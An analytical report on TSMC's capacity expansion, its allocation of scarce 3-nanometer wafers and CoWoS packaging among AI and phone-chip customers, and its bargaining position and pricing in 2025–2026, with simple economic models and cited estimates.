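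TSMC probably needed more N3 capacity than it expected because demand for large AI chips added to demand for phone chips instead of replacing it. Apple used N3 first, and AI chip designers, including Nvidia with Rubin, came later. TSMC also uses N3 to make chips for phones and cars, and base dies, the chips at the bottom of HBM stacks. N3's share of wafer revenue rose from 25% in the first quarter of 2026 to 33% in the third.

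The newest of these fabs carry more risk. Two of the four are due to start volume production in 2028, the year Nvidia plans to release Feynman, which press reports say will use A16. If so, TSMC would need other customers, or continuing orders for older AI chips, to keep those two fabs busy. It could perhaps convert the equipment again, but that may be harder than moving from N5 to N3 because N2 and its successors use a different kind of transistor.

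TSMC is still investing in N2 while it expands N3. Wei said in October that the N2 family's annual capacity would more than double in 2027. TSMC was already building nearly 20 fabs worldwide when he spoke, and it planned 13 advanced-process and packaging fabs in Taiwan and five or six fabs abroad over the next few years.

### Does TSMC build too slowly?

Even these plans fall short of demand, and some observers think TSMC should have started earlier. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Tim Culpan's newsletter Culpium, called TSMC "unwilling/unable to expand capacity fast enough to meet Nvidia's book", meaning Nvidia's orders. In support, he cited a 2024 remark by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that investing too little in AI was a much greater risk than investing too much.

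Culpan thinks that the criticism is wrong and unfair. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has about the same gross margin as TSMC, but it risks much less on equipment relative to its size. Nvidia risks less still:

| Company, 2024 | Capital spending as a share of revenue | Depreciation as a share of cost of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Over 33% | 45% |
| Alphabet | 15% | 10% |
| Nvidia | 2.5% | 5.7% |

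Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years a company uses it, and it doesn't fall when sales do. If AI demand collapsed, Nvidia's main risk would be unsold chips. Culpan calculates that Nvidia could have written off its entire inventory in October 2025 and still had a gross margin close to TSMC's. TSMC would be left with unneeded fabs that it still had to depreciate. It also depends on fewer customers than either of the other two companies.

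The model helps explain the disagreement. Evans's complaint makes sense if one counts everyone's profits, in which case the best capacity is 189. Culpan takes the view of a foundry that bears the loss alone and therefore builds 150. He gives a good reason for TSMC to build less than Nvidia wants, but he doesn't show that TSMC has built the right amount even for its own shareholders.

His figures allow a rough check. TSMC's gross margin in 2024 was about 56%, so manufacturing costs were 44 for every 100 of revenue. If depreciation made up 45% of those costs, capacity cost about 20 and everything else about 24. A missed sale would then cost TSMC 56 and an idle unit only 20, so the ratio would be 56 / (56 + 20), or 0.74. With demand between 100 and 200, TSMC should build 174. The ratio is too high for new capacity because these averages include a lot of old, fully depreciated equipment, and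 a new N2 fab costs much more per wafer. Still, TSMC's profits give it a stronger reason to expand than the simple example suggests, and its gross margin has since risen to 66%.

The cost of a shortage to TSMC also depends on whether customers wait or leave. If they wait, TSMC sells the wafer later and loses much less than the full profit. Most designers have to wait, at least at first, because moving to another foundry takes years. A shortage therefore costs TSMC less than it would cost a company whose customers could easily leave, and it can even strengthen TSMC's position in negotiations. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply-chain sources heard TSMC asserting its bargaining power more openly on the October call. There is no evidence that TSMC keeps capacity short on purpose, though, and it has been building faster as the shortage has continued.

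TSMC would lose more than one year's orders if customers left for good, and Wei seems to have become more concerned about this during 2026. In April, he said TSMC plans capacity to meet its customers' demand, not in response to competitors. In July, he said it always considers the competition, and in October he said it had no intention of leaving business to others. By then, TSMC was also looking at sites in Texas and discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory project started by Tesla and SpaceX. Wei said TSMC would have to operate any such fab itself.

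Wei is more relaxed about packaging. TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight in July that it was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed competing suppliers, including Intel. If another company packages the dies, TSMC can still sell the wafers, which bring in most of its revenue.

Events in 2026 support part of Evans's criticism. TSMC's forecast for revenue growth rose from about 30% to 44% within nine months, and customers still wanted more chips than it could make, so more capacity would have been profitable. But TSMC would have had to start building much of it in 2023 or earlier, when the AI boom had barely begun. Culpan's warning about a downturn hasn't come true so far, and it applies more to the fabs TSMC is building now, most of which won't reach full production for several years.

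TSMC is taking a larger risk than it was when Culpan wrote in January. Its 2026 budget is 47–56% higher than its 2025 spending, so capital spending is growing faster than sales, although Huang said in April that he expected sales to grow faster over the next several years. The cloud companies have also raised their budgets, so Alphabet probably has more at stake than the 2024 figures show. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports that in October Wei still saw a large gap between supply and demand. Customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC expanded, and he couldn't tell whether the gap would grow or shrink.

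## Who gets wafers and packaging when there are not enough?

In 2026, TSMC couldn't meet demand for its advanced wafers or packaging, so it had to decide which customers would get less than they wanted. On TSMC's April earnings call, C.C. Wei said that although capacity was tight, "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". He didn't explain how TSMC divides its output. Treating customers alike still requires a rule for dividing it, and rules that all sound fair can produce very different allocations.

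Outsiders can try to infer how TSMC allocates capacity from the shares that customers seem to get. They have estimates of those shares, some much better than others, but almost no information about what each customer ordered. If Nvidia received 58% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, for example, TSMC may have favored it, or Nvidia may have placed 58% of the orders.

### Three rules for dividing scarce capacity

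Operations researchers have studied how to divide scarce supply since the 1990s, mostly for manufacturers that supply several retailers. In 1997, Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang described how buyers who expect a shortage order more than they need, a practice now called shortage gaming. Two years later, Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere compared the rules a supplier might use to divide its supply and worked out how buyers would respond to each.

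Suppose a foundry can make 100 wafers, designer A needs 80 and designer B needs 40. The foundry could divide its capacity in proportion to orders, so that each designer gets

allocation = capacity × own order / total orders

If both designers order what they need, A gets 67 wafers and B gets 33, which is 83% of what each needs. But A can raise its allocation to 75 by ordering 120. If B responds by ordering 60, the allocations return to 67 and 33, but the foundry now has orders for 180 wafers when the designers need only 120.

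| Rule | A gets (needs 80) | B gets (needs 40) |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to orders: A orders 80, B orders 40 | 67 | 33 |
| In proportion to orders: A orders 120, B orders 40 | 75 | 25 |
| In proportion to orders: A orders 120, B orders 60 | 67 | 33 |
| Equal shares | 60 | 40 |
| By past sales, if A bought 80 last year and B bought 20 | 80 | 20 |

The proportional rule doesn't stop orders from rising further. The designers need 120 wafers and the foundry can make only 100, so at least one designer is always short and can get more by ordering more. Inflated orders can also mislead the foundry when it expands. If it believed them and built capacity for 150, A would receive 100 wafers and B 50, which is 30 more in total than they need. Designers have a reason to hold back only if over-ordering hurts them, for example because they have paid in advance.

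With equal shares, the foundry first offers each designer 50 wafers. B takes only 40, so the other 10 go to A. Neither designer can gain by exaggerating, because B already has everything it needs and A gets whatever B leaves. But A, the larger customer, bears the whole shortage.

That can be wasteful. If A earns 300 on each wafer and B earns 40, moving 20 wafers from B to A would raise their combined profit by 5,200. But the foundry would have to know which designer earns more, and both would claim to. Cachon and Lariviere proved that no rule can both get buyers to order honestly and maximize their combined profit.

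A foundry that allocates by past sales can ignore current orders, except to avoid giving a customer more than it wants. In the example, B gets half of what it needs however much it orders, and a new customer gets nothing. Car makers have long allocated popular models to dealers this way. Cachon and Lariviere found that this method gives buyers a reason to keep buying in slack periods, because buying less in those periods reduces their allocation in the next shortage.

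### Who used TSMC's capacity in 2025

Epoch AI offers the most useful public estimates for 2025 because it publishes its method. It estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon produced each quarter, largely from financial reports. It then uses die sizes, yields and memory per chip to work out how much of each component those chips required, including the unsold ones, and divides each designer's use by the total supply.

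The supply of logic wafers is easier to estimate than packaging capacity, because TSMC reports its revenue by node. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometer wafers in the fourth quarter of 2025, which is about 400,000 wafers at an assumed $20,000 each. SemiAnalysis put the number at 385,000. TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS packaging capacity, so Epoch AI estimates it by interpolating linearly between year-end figures from analysts and the trade press.

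In a shorter summary of the same work, Epoch AI says that the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers (3 to 5 nanometers). Its fuller account gives slightly lower figures. The two versions make different assumptions about timing, such as whether a designer uses a logic wafer 10 or 16 weeks before shipping the finished chip.

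| Component | Four designers, 2025 | Nvidia, 2024 | Nvidia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 10–12% | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% to over 90% | 53.4% | 58.5% |
| HBM, by value | About 90% or slightly more | 45.6% | 69.3% |

Google used about 13% of CoWoS capacity and AMD just under 9%, which leaves roughly 7% for Amazon. A leaked or reposted Morgan Stanley note puts Nvidia's share at a similar level, 54% in 2024 and 62% in 2025. The agreement is reassuring, but the estimates may not be fully independent, because everyone who estimates CoWoS capacity relies on much the same supply-chain reports.

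The main shortage moved from CoWoS packaging to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter and 84% in the last, after TSMC had expanded it quickly. Over the same period, their use of HBM rose to 97% of supply. Other designers also use CoWoS, and the estimate has a margin of error, so the remaining 16% of capacity may not have been idle.

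TSMC doesn't allocate HBM, but it gains little by reserving packaging capacity for a customer that has no HBM to put in the package. Nvidia's growing share of HBM may therefore have helped it use, and perhaps obtain, more CoWoS capacity.

Some of Nvidia's capacity went into chips it couldn't sell at the time. In 2025, new US export rules left it with an estimated 600,000–700,000 H20 processors made for China. According to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI, Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of the year. Other designers might have used that packaging for chips they could sell immediately, although nobody could have known that Nvidia's chips would go unsold when it placed the orders.

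### How 3-nanometer wafers became scarce

In 2025, logic wafers were not the main limit on AI chip production. Epoch AI thinks Apple probably used more 3-nanometer wafers than all four AI chip designers combined. Most AI chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell, Google's sixth-generation TPU (its in-house AI processor) and Amazon's Trainium2, were still made on the 5-nanometer family of processes.

The next generation of each moved to 3 nanometers at about the same time. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all need N3 wafers, and so does Vera, the processor Nvidia pairs with Rubin. Phone and laptop chips were already using the node. In April 2026, Wei expected supply to remain very tight, and an analyst on the call took this to include 2027.

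UBS expects cloud AI products to grow from 35% of N3 demand in 2026 to 72% in 2027, according to *谁在抢CoWoS？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The bank expects Nvidia's share to rise from 10% to 30% and Broadcom's from 10% to 16%, while Apple's falls from 38% to 14%. These are one bank's forecasts, reported second-hand, so the direction is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

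SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* models AI demand as 86% of N3 output in 2027. The firm calls TSMC a "kingmaker" and says AI customers are getting clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. That would be hard to reconcile with a proportional rule. But the same analysis gives a second reason for the shift. Phone makers had already planned to move to N2, and tight N3 supply encouraged them to move sooner.

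Apple's smaller share is therefore weak evidence that TSMC pushed it out. If N3 output grew by half in 2027, a fall from 38% to 14% would still mean about 45% fewer N3 wafers for Apple. Apple, which is moving its newest phones to N2, might want roughly that many N3 wafers or considerably more. The forecasts don't separate the wafers Apple no longer needs from those it can't get.

### CoWoS in 2026 and 2027

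TSMC's packaging was also in short supply, which not everyone had expected. In June 2025, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, said a shortage in 2026 was relatively unlikely and forecast that TSMC would reach 88,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of that year. By mid-2026, 华尔街见闻 reported that 120,000–140,000 a month was expected. Even so, Wei called capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

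华尔街见闻 also relays Morgan Stanley's forecast of how many CoWoS wafers each customer will need:

| Customer | 2026, thousand wafers | 2027, thousand wafers | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780 | About 1,200 | 56% → 45% |
| Broadcom | 300 | 484 | 22% → 18% |
| AMD | 130 | 530 | 9% → 20% |
| Amazon's AWS | 88 | 126 | 6% → 5% |
| MediaTek | 40 | 180 | 3% → 7% |
| Others | 46 | 140 | 3% → 5% |
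| Total | 1,384 | 2,682 | |

Nvidia's share falls even though it needs over 50% more wafers, because AMD's need quadruples. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reported the drop in August as a coming change in TSMC's allocation and attributed it to demand for processors that run AI agents. That wording overstates the bank's numbers, which cover only what customers will need. TSMC has announced no such allocation.

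They also include packaging that TSMC won't do itself. More than half of AMD's increase comes from its Venice server processor, whose wafer needs rise from about 50,000 to 270,000, according to Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027*. 华尔街见闻 says AMD relies mainly on outside companies to package Venice. If we leave Venice out altogether, AMD's share rises only from 6% to 11%, and Nvidia's falls from 58% to about 50%. So Nvidia may still get around half of TSMC's own CoWoS capacity in 2027.

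Google is another important customer, but the table doesn't list it because the partners that help design its TPUs place the orders with TSMC. Some of Broadcom's wafers are for TPUs, and a supplier told 华尔街见闻 that MediaTek's AI business comes mainly from a new TPU, the v8t. MediaTek's rapid growth therefore comes largely from Google's demand. Epoch AI instead counts TPU wafers as Google's, whichever partner orders them.

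The size of the CoWoS shortage in 2027 is uncertain. 华尔街见闻 cites an unnamed institution that expects a gap of about 700,000 wafers. UBS's figures imply a much smaller one. UBS expects industry capacity to grow from 160,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 250,000 a month by the end of 2027. If growth is steady, that averages 205,000 a month, or 2.46 million for the year, just under the 2.475 million UBS expects customers to need. If demand instead matches Morgan Stanley's higher estimate, the same capacity would leave about 8% of it unmet.

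TSMC may expand faster still. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported market talk that monthly output would reach at least 200,000 wafers that year. But she also wrote that TSMC had not yet ordered some of the equipment, which took at least seven to nine months to arrive.

Customers' shares can also change when one of them orders less. Saleem, in *Morgan Stanley*, relays the bank's account that AMD and Broadcom gave up CoWoS-S capacity because their own demand was weak, allowing TSMC to convert the lines to CoWoS-L for Nvidia. In that case, Nvidia's larger share didn't come at AMD's expense. Epoch AI independently notes that AMD's MI325X processor sold less well than expected.

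### Amazon gets more, but not enough

In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC was adjusting its allocation as major customers changed their orders. Supply-chain sources said that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced processes and packaging, and that Annapurna, the AWS subsidiary that designs Amazon's chips, was getting more 3-nanometer capacity because it had taped out more AI chips. The headline also mentions shifts involving MediaTek and Google's TPU. The sources are unnamed, but their explanation is useful because taped-out designs are ready to manufacture, which makes them better evidence of real demand than a forecast.

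The extra wafers evidently didn't meet Amazon's needs. In early December, Morgan Stanley cut its estimate of 2027 Trainium3 supply from 2.38 million chips to 2 million, according to *Morgan Stanley Trims Amazon's 2027 Trainium3 Forecast to 2 Million Chips* (Faisal, 2026). The bank cited competition for TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity and limits on other components and data centers. Faisal relays the bank's note for a small news site, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

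Amazon's own comments are stronger evidence that it is short of capacity. Faisal reports that Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's chip work, has called TSMC's manufacturing capacity a key constraint. A day later, DIGITIMES's *CoWoS吃緊不找三星英特爾？* (2026) reported that an AWS chip executive was staying with TSMC and its Taiwanese partners despite tight CoWoS supply, and wanted them to expand more aggressively. Amazon benefits from pressing its suppliers to build more, so we can't judge the size of the shortage from these comments.

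### Apple has to compete for wafers

Apple was long the customer least likely to face a shortage. But in January 2026, the newsletter Culpium reported that Apple had to fight for capacity and could no longer count on a place in TSMC's fabs. Its unnamed supply-chain sources said that Wei had visited Apple in August 2025 and had also told the company about a price rise.

According to the newsletter, AI processors take up much more of a wafer than phone chips do. In the earlier yield example, a wafer held about 640 phone processors or 65 large AI dies, so a million AI dies need roughly ten times as many wafers as a million phone chips, even before accounting for yield losses. TSMC's AI customers can therefore outgrow Apple while selling far fewer chips.

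Culpium's report supports the claim that Apple lost its guaranteed place, but it gives no figure for any shortfall in wafers and names no Apple product that TSMC delayed. Apple remained a major buyer of N2, and its chips come from at least a dozen TSMC fabs, many of which AI designers have little use for. Chen's September report that Apple still dominated advanced capacity alongside Nvidia suggests Apple was competing from a strong position.

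### Did Google cut its TPU target?

The report about Google is more specific but harder to check. Duprey, who writes about stocks, writes in *Here's Why Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Holds the Keys to AI's Explosive Growth* that Google lowered its 2026 production target from about 4 million TPUs to 3 million because it couldn't get enough CoWoS capacity. Duprey adds that Nvidia had secured over half of that capacity through 2027.

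Duprey's figures of 4 million and 3 million come from a single report in Korea Economic Daily, a South Korean business newspaper. He doesn't say who gave the paper the figures, and he cites no confirmation or denial from Google or TSMC. He mentions earlier reports of limits on TPU production but doesn't name the outlets.

Estimates from Epoch AI allow a rough check of whether the numbers are plausible. Epoch projects about 441,000 TPUs for the first quarter of 2026, with a likely range of 261,000 to 628,000. To reach 3 million for the year, Google would have to average about 850,000 in each remaining quarter, nearly twice the first-quarter figure. To reach 4 million, it would need almost 1.2 million a quarter. Google would have had to increase production very quickly to meet even the lower target, and the higher one might have been out of reach for reasons other than packaging.

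The missing million TPUs would have needed about 50,000 CoWoS wafers, or about 6% of what Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to need in 2026. This estimate assumes 20 TPUs per wafer, based on MediaTek's forecast of 180,000 wafers for 3.6 million TPUs in 2027. TSMC could probably have freed up that many wafers by giving Nvidia slightly less, but Google would also have needed the logic wafers and memory.

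But shortage gaming could also explain the cut. If Google needed only 3 million TPUs and asked for 4 million, it lost nothing when it lowered the target to 3 million. The report doesn't show how many TPUs Google would have bought without the shortage.

### Which rule fits the evidence?

TSMC doesn't divide its CoWoS capacity equally among its AI customers. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to use about nine times as much as AWS in 2026, even though AWS is asking for more. Under equal division, Nvidia could get more than AWS only after AWS had received everything it ordered.

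Allocation by past sales would explain why Nvidia's share of CoWoS has stayed between about 53% and 62% since 2024. It doesn't explain the changes on N3, where UBS expects Nvidia's share to triple in a year and Apple's to fall by more than half. A new Annapurna design also wouldn't get extra wafers under a strict version of this rule. TSMC may still give some weight to a customer's history, especially for one that proved reliable in earlier downturns.

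A rule based on current orders fits better, provided that TSMC first reduces the orders it doesn't believe. Wei has described checking whether customers' data centers exist and have power. If TSMC allocates by the demand it can confirm, a designer gains less by exaggerating its orders, and one whose customers are building data centers quickly gets more supply. TSMC could apply this rule to every customer and still shift wafers from phones to AI. Wei said in April that rising memory prices had weakened the market for cheaper phones and PCs, so some customers in that market may simply have ordered less.

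DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) says that TSMC was supplying CoWoS to AI accelerator customers first, and that orders for server processors were moving to outside packaging companies. Orders alone don't explain this, because demand for those processors was growing fast, and dividing TSMC's capacity in proportion to orders should have given them more of it.

If the report is right, TSMC puts some products ahead of others. That could fit Wei's statement, because AMD and Nvidia each sell both accelerators and server processors. The two would be harder to reconcile if TSMC packaged Nvidia's server processors itself while AMD had to use other companies. Nvidia's Vera uses a form of CoWoS, but it is unclear who packages it, and AMD may have chosen outside companies for Venice because they were cheaper.

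## Who has the stronger bargaining position, TSMC or its largest customers?

As of late 2026, a shortage of capacity gives TSMC the stronger position on price, even against Nvidia and Apple. It could sell much of the capacity they use to other customers, and they can't soon get comparable chips anywhere else. But TSMC has raised prices far less than the shortage would allow, partly because it will still need these customers when the shortage ends.

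### How much each side depends on the other

TSMC reports how much its largest customers spend but doesn't name them. According to figures from the annual report for 2025, cited in Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* (2026), the largest customer accounted for NT$726.9 billion, or 19% of revenue, and the second largest for NT$645.1 billion, or 17%. A Taiwan News article that user nl (2026) reposted on the SemiWiki forum converts the first figure to $23.2 billion.

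Reporters identified the largest customer as Nvidia because Jensen Huang had said on a podcast in January 2026 that his company now held that position. The figures support his claim. The largest customer in 2025 had accounted for 12% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, so it was very unlikely to be Apple, which had been TSMC's largest customer for years. This customer's purchases more than doubled in 2025, which fits the growth in AI chips. The second-largest customer's purchases grew by only 3.3%, and its share of revenue fell from 22%.

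The change in ranking surprised some analysts. In January, Kundojjala and colleagues still ranked Apple first. If Apple is the second-largest customer, it spent about $20.6 billion in 2025, not the $24 billion they estimated. That is a reason to treat their firm's other estimates of Apple's purchases as approximate.

Nvidia has probably extended its lead since. Analyst estimates in MacRumors' *Nvidia Overtakes Apple as TSMC's Biggest Customer* (2026) have Nvidia spending $33 billion at TSMC in 2026, or 22% of TSMC's revenue, and Apple spending $27 billion, or 18%. Those figures imply total revenue of $150 billion, but TSMC is now on track for about $176 billion. If the percentages are right, Nvidia will spend nearly $39 billion.

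TSMC's bills are also a large part of Nvidia's costs. Nvidia had revenue of $215.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Culpium puts the gross margin Nvidia can earn at over 70%, so Nvidia's cost of sales was at most about $65 billion. TSMC's $23.2 billion in bills comes to roughly 36% of that. The estimate is rough because the two companies' years end a month apart and some of the chips Nvidia bought went into inventory.

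Much of the rest goes to memory makers. Epoch AI estimates the cost of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 from a wafer price of $17,000, a die yield of around 60% and a memory price of around $15 per gigabyte. At those prices, and with about 65 dies on a wafer, the chip's two processor dies cost about $870 together, while its 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory cost $2,880. TSMC also charges for packaging, which the $870 doesn't include.

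These figures show that Nvidia is much more sensitive to supply than to price. If TSMC had charged it 10% more for everything in 2025, Nvidia would have paid an extra $2.3 billion, or about 1% of its revenue. Without TSMC's wafers, it would have had almost no AI processors to sell.

TSMC would also suffer if Nvidia left, but during a shortage it could replace much of the business. On TSMC's July 2026 call, an analyst said that he and his colleagues assumed demand for 3-nanometer and newer processes was 30–50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". If the analysts were roughly right, other customers' unmet demand was larger than the capacity Nvidia used, judging by Nvidia's share of TSMC's revenue. TSMC couldn't reassign Nvidia's capacity at once, because the other customers would need finished designs and enough memory and packaging.

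### A simple bargaining model

Economists often analyze a negotiation by asking what each side would get if the talks failed. In a common model, based on work by the mathematician John Nash, each side receives what it could have earned elsewhere, and the two split the rest equally.

Suppose a deal between a foundry and a designer is worth 100 to them together. The foundry could earn 60 by serving other customers, and the designer could earn 20 by using another supplier or selling an older product. The deal creates an extra 20, so each side gets 10 of it. The foundry ends up with 70 and the designer with 30. In general,

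foundry's share = F + (V − F − D) / 2

where V is the value of the deal, F what the foundry could earn elsewhere and D what the designer could earn elsewhere.

In a shortage, other customers will pay more for the same capacity. If that raises the foundry's alternative to 70, the deal creates only an extra 10. The foundry now gets 75 and the designer 25, although the designer's product is as valuable as before.

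| Situation | Foundry's alternative | Designer's alternative | Foundry gets | Designer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal supply | 60 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| Shortage | 70 | 20 | 75 | 25 |
| Fab built for one customer | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

The equal split is an assumption, but the shortage would also hurt a designer that bargained harder. If the designer could always get three quarters of the extra value, its share would still fall from 35 to 27.5.

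Even in the shortage, the same designer can still get its wafers first, because the foundry earns 75 by serving it and 70 by serving someone else. A customer with a very valuable product can therefore pay a higher price than before and still be served ahead of others, so Nvidia's large share of TSMC's packaging doesn't show that the company also gets low prices.

A customer's size normally helps it negotiate. A foundry can easily find another buyer for 1% of its capacity, but to replace a customer that uses 20%, it may have to accept buyers who will pay much less. That lowers F, the average amount it could get from replacement buyers. When many customers are waiting, the foundry can replace even a large one without accepting such low prices, so size gives the customer less leverage.

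### TSMC's margins and prices

TSMC's gross margin is now well above the 40% Apple offered it in 2010. It was 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025) and 62.3% in the fourth. It reached 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, then slipped to 66.4% in the third. The forecast for the fourth quarter is 65–67%, according to 张's translation of the October call.

Bargaining power explains only part of this rise. TSMC mainly credited lower costs, a favorable exchange rate and fuller factories for the margin in late 2025. A fuller factory spreads its depreciation over more wafers, which raises the margin even if prices don't change. The margin can also fall while TSMC's bargaining position is strong. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the third-quarter decline to larger shipments from the 2-nanometer process, which is less profitable while it is new.

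Reports of price increases are more direct evidence. In August 2025, Wei told Apple that TSMC would raise its prices, and Culpium's unnamed sources called the increase the largest in years. The newsletter gives no figure, but it reports that Tim Cook and his team accepted the increase. Wei had been hinting at increases on earnings calls for several quarters, so Apple can't have been completely surprised.

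A wider increase is due in 2027. CNA's *日經亞洲：台積電2027漲晶片價格 基本漲幅5%至10%* (2026), relaying a Nikkei Asia report based on several unnamed sources, puts the basic increase at 5–10% for both advanced and older processes. The sources attributed it to the rising cost of materials, equipment and overseas fabs. TechNews' *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (2026) adds that the increase varies by customer and product and that TSMC had already finished negotiating. *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026) quotes a TSMC spokesperson calling the decision "not opportunistic".

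The cost explanation is plausible. Starting from a margin of 66%, a 5% increase on every wafer would raise it to 67.6% if costs stayed the same, and a 10% increase would raise it to 69.1%. But according to 张's translation, TSMC expects its newer overseas fabs to reduce the margin by 3–4 percentage points over the next few years, compared with nearly 2 in 2026. A 5% increase would roughly cover the additional reduction. A 10% increase would more than cover it unless materials and equipment also became much more expensive.

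Still, a supplier with a 66% margin could have absorbed some of these costs. TSMC can pass them on because its customers have few alternatives, and those alternatives may become more expensive too. *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* (Li, 2026) reports discussion of whether the increase will let Intel and other chip companies raise their prices. In the model, that would lower D, the value of the designer's alternative, and increase the foundry's share again.

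In October, Wei said TSMC prices wafers flexibly, depending on where it makes them and which technology it uses (三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026)). A customer that wants wafers from Arizona can therefore expect to pay some of the extra cost of making them there.

Smaller designers are more vulnerable to higher prices than Nvidia is. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that Taiwanese design firms were told to expect increases of 10% to more than 20% from TSMC and other foundries. If they can't pass these increases on, their gross margins could fall by 4–5 percentage points, and some are prepared to drop products. The notices cover several foundries and many kinds of wafer, so they don't show that TSMC charges small customers more than large ones for the same wafers.

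TSMC may also be asking for safer payment terms. TechSpot relays a report by 快科技, citing industry sources, that TSMC now sets a credit limit for each customer after reviewing its balance sheet, past defaults and business outlook. Customers must pay cash for any part of an order above the limit. This would protect TSMC from some of the risk that a customer can't pay. It might also benefit Nvidia and Apple, which could pay cash much more easily than a young AI chip company.

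### Why TSMC doesn't charge what the shortage would allow

In July, an analyst pointed out to Wei that TSMC was no longer the most profitable chip manufacturer, even though it had fewer competitors than the memory makers. Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. TSMC's was 67.7%, and to reach 86% without cutting costs, it would have to charge about 2.3 times as much for every wafer.

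Wei gave several reasons for not raising prices steeply. He said that TSMC is its customers' partner and that he doesn't want to "squeeze them out from the market". In his view, they could not survive a sudden increase to four or five times the current price. He also said that TSMC needs a margin high enough to keep expanding, which benefits its customers too, and that it wants them to trust it.

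Keeping customers in business is a good reason for TSMC to hold down prices for makers of cheap phone chips, but a weaker one for Nvidia. If TSMC had charged 2.3 times as much, Nvidia's 2025 bill would have risen by about $30 billion, a fifth of its roughly $151 billion gross profit. Even at four times the price, Nvidia would have kept more than half of that profit. If TSMC's price increases already vary by customer, it could in principle charge Nvidia more without raising prices for everyone.

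Trust is a better explanation for why TSMC doesn't take full advantage of its bargaining position. A designer commits to a process years before it buys most of its wafers, and by then it can't easily switch foundries. Wei quoted a customer as saying that choosing a foundry is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven". If TSMC exploited designers once they had committed, those designers would have a strong reason to pay for a second supplier next time, even one with a worse process.

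In the bargaining example, the foundry could earn more in the long run by not using all its leverage during a shortage. The designer would then accept as little as 20, so the foundry could hold out for 80 instead of 75, an extra 5 a year, or 20 over four years. But if the designer resented this and left for good once supply returned to normal, the foundry would earn 60 a year from other customers instead of the 70 it could have had. After two years, it would have lost the 20 it gained.

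Wei prefers to present moderate prices as loyalty, but the reported increases of 5–10% are consistent with what he said, because they are small next to a shortage he calls very big. TSMC is handling most of the shortage by allocating supply among customers instead of raising prices until enough of them drop out.

### Several strong customers instead of one

A foundry that depends on one large customer has a weak bargaining position once it has built capacity for that customer. If nobody else wants the capacity, the foundry's alternative might be worth only 20 in the model, and its share of the deal falls to 50. TSMC faced this risk with the 20-nanometer capacity it built for Apple.

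Having a second strong customer improves TSMC's bargaining position. If Apple rejects a price for 3-nanometer wafers, TSMC can offer them to Nvidia, and if Nvidia rejects it, TSMC can offer them to Apple. Kundojjala and colleagues argue that TSMC can now use demand from each company's sector to protect the prices it charges the other. This works less well in packaging, because Apple's phone chips use InFO and Nvidia's processors use CoWoS, on different production lines. Kundojjala and colleagues expect the two companies to compete more directly for packaging as Apple's larger Mac chips adopt SoIC stacking.

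TSMC has been adding customers at the leading edge, but its sales have become more concentrated. According to SemiAnalysis, Fab 18 in Tainan, which makes its 3-nanometer chips, had 4 customers in 2020 and 45 in 2025. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC listed sales concentration as a risk and said its ten largest customers accounted for 68% of revenue in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 76% in 2024.

On the July call, an analyst suggested that TSMC relied on its five largest customers more than ever. "No, that's not our concern," Wei replied. He said TSMC was very happy to see its customers grow, and that the growth wasn't limited to the biggest ones, because there were "a lot of new players in the AI industry".

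Having several large customers strengthens TSMC's bargaining position more than it reduces its risk. If Nvidia asks for a lower price, TSMC can try to sell the capacity to AMD, Broadcom or Amazon instead. But all of these companies depend on spending by much the same group of cloud companies and AI developers, so their orders would probably fall together if that spending fell. A one-third drop in high-performance computing revenue would reduce TSMC's total revenue by about 23%, with everything else unchanged.

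### What Apple is worth if AI demand falls

Apple is useful to TSMC partly because its orders don't depend much on AI spending. As Culpium points out, Apple also uses a much wider range of TSMC's fabs than Nvidia, which buys mostly at or near the leading edge. Kundojjala and colleagues describe Apple as the predictable base that justifies building fabs and Nvidia as the source of extra profit.

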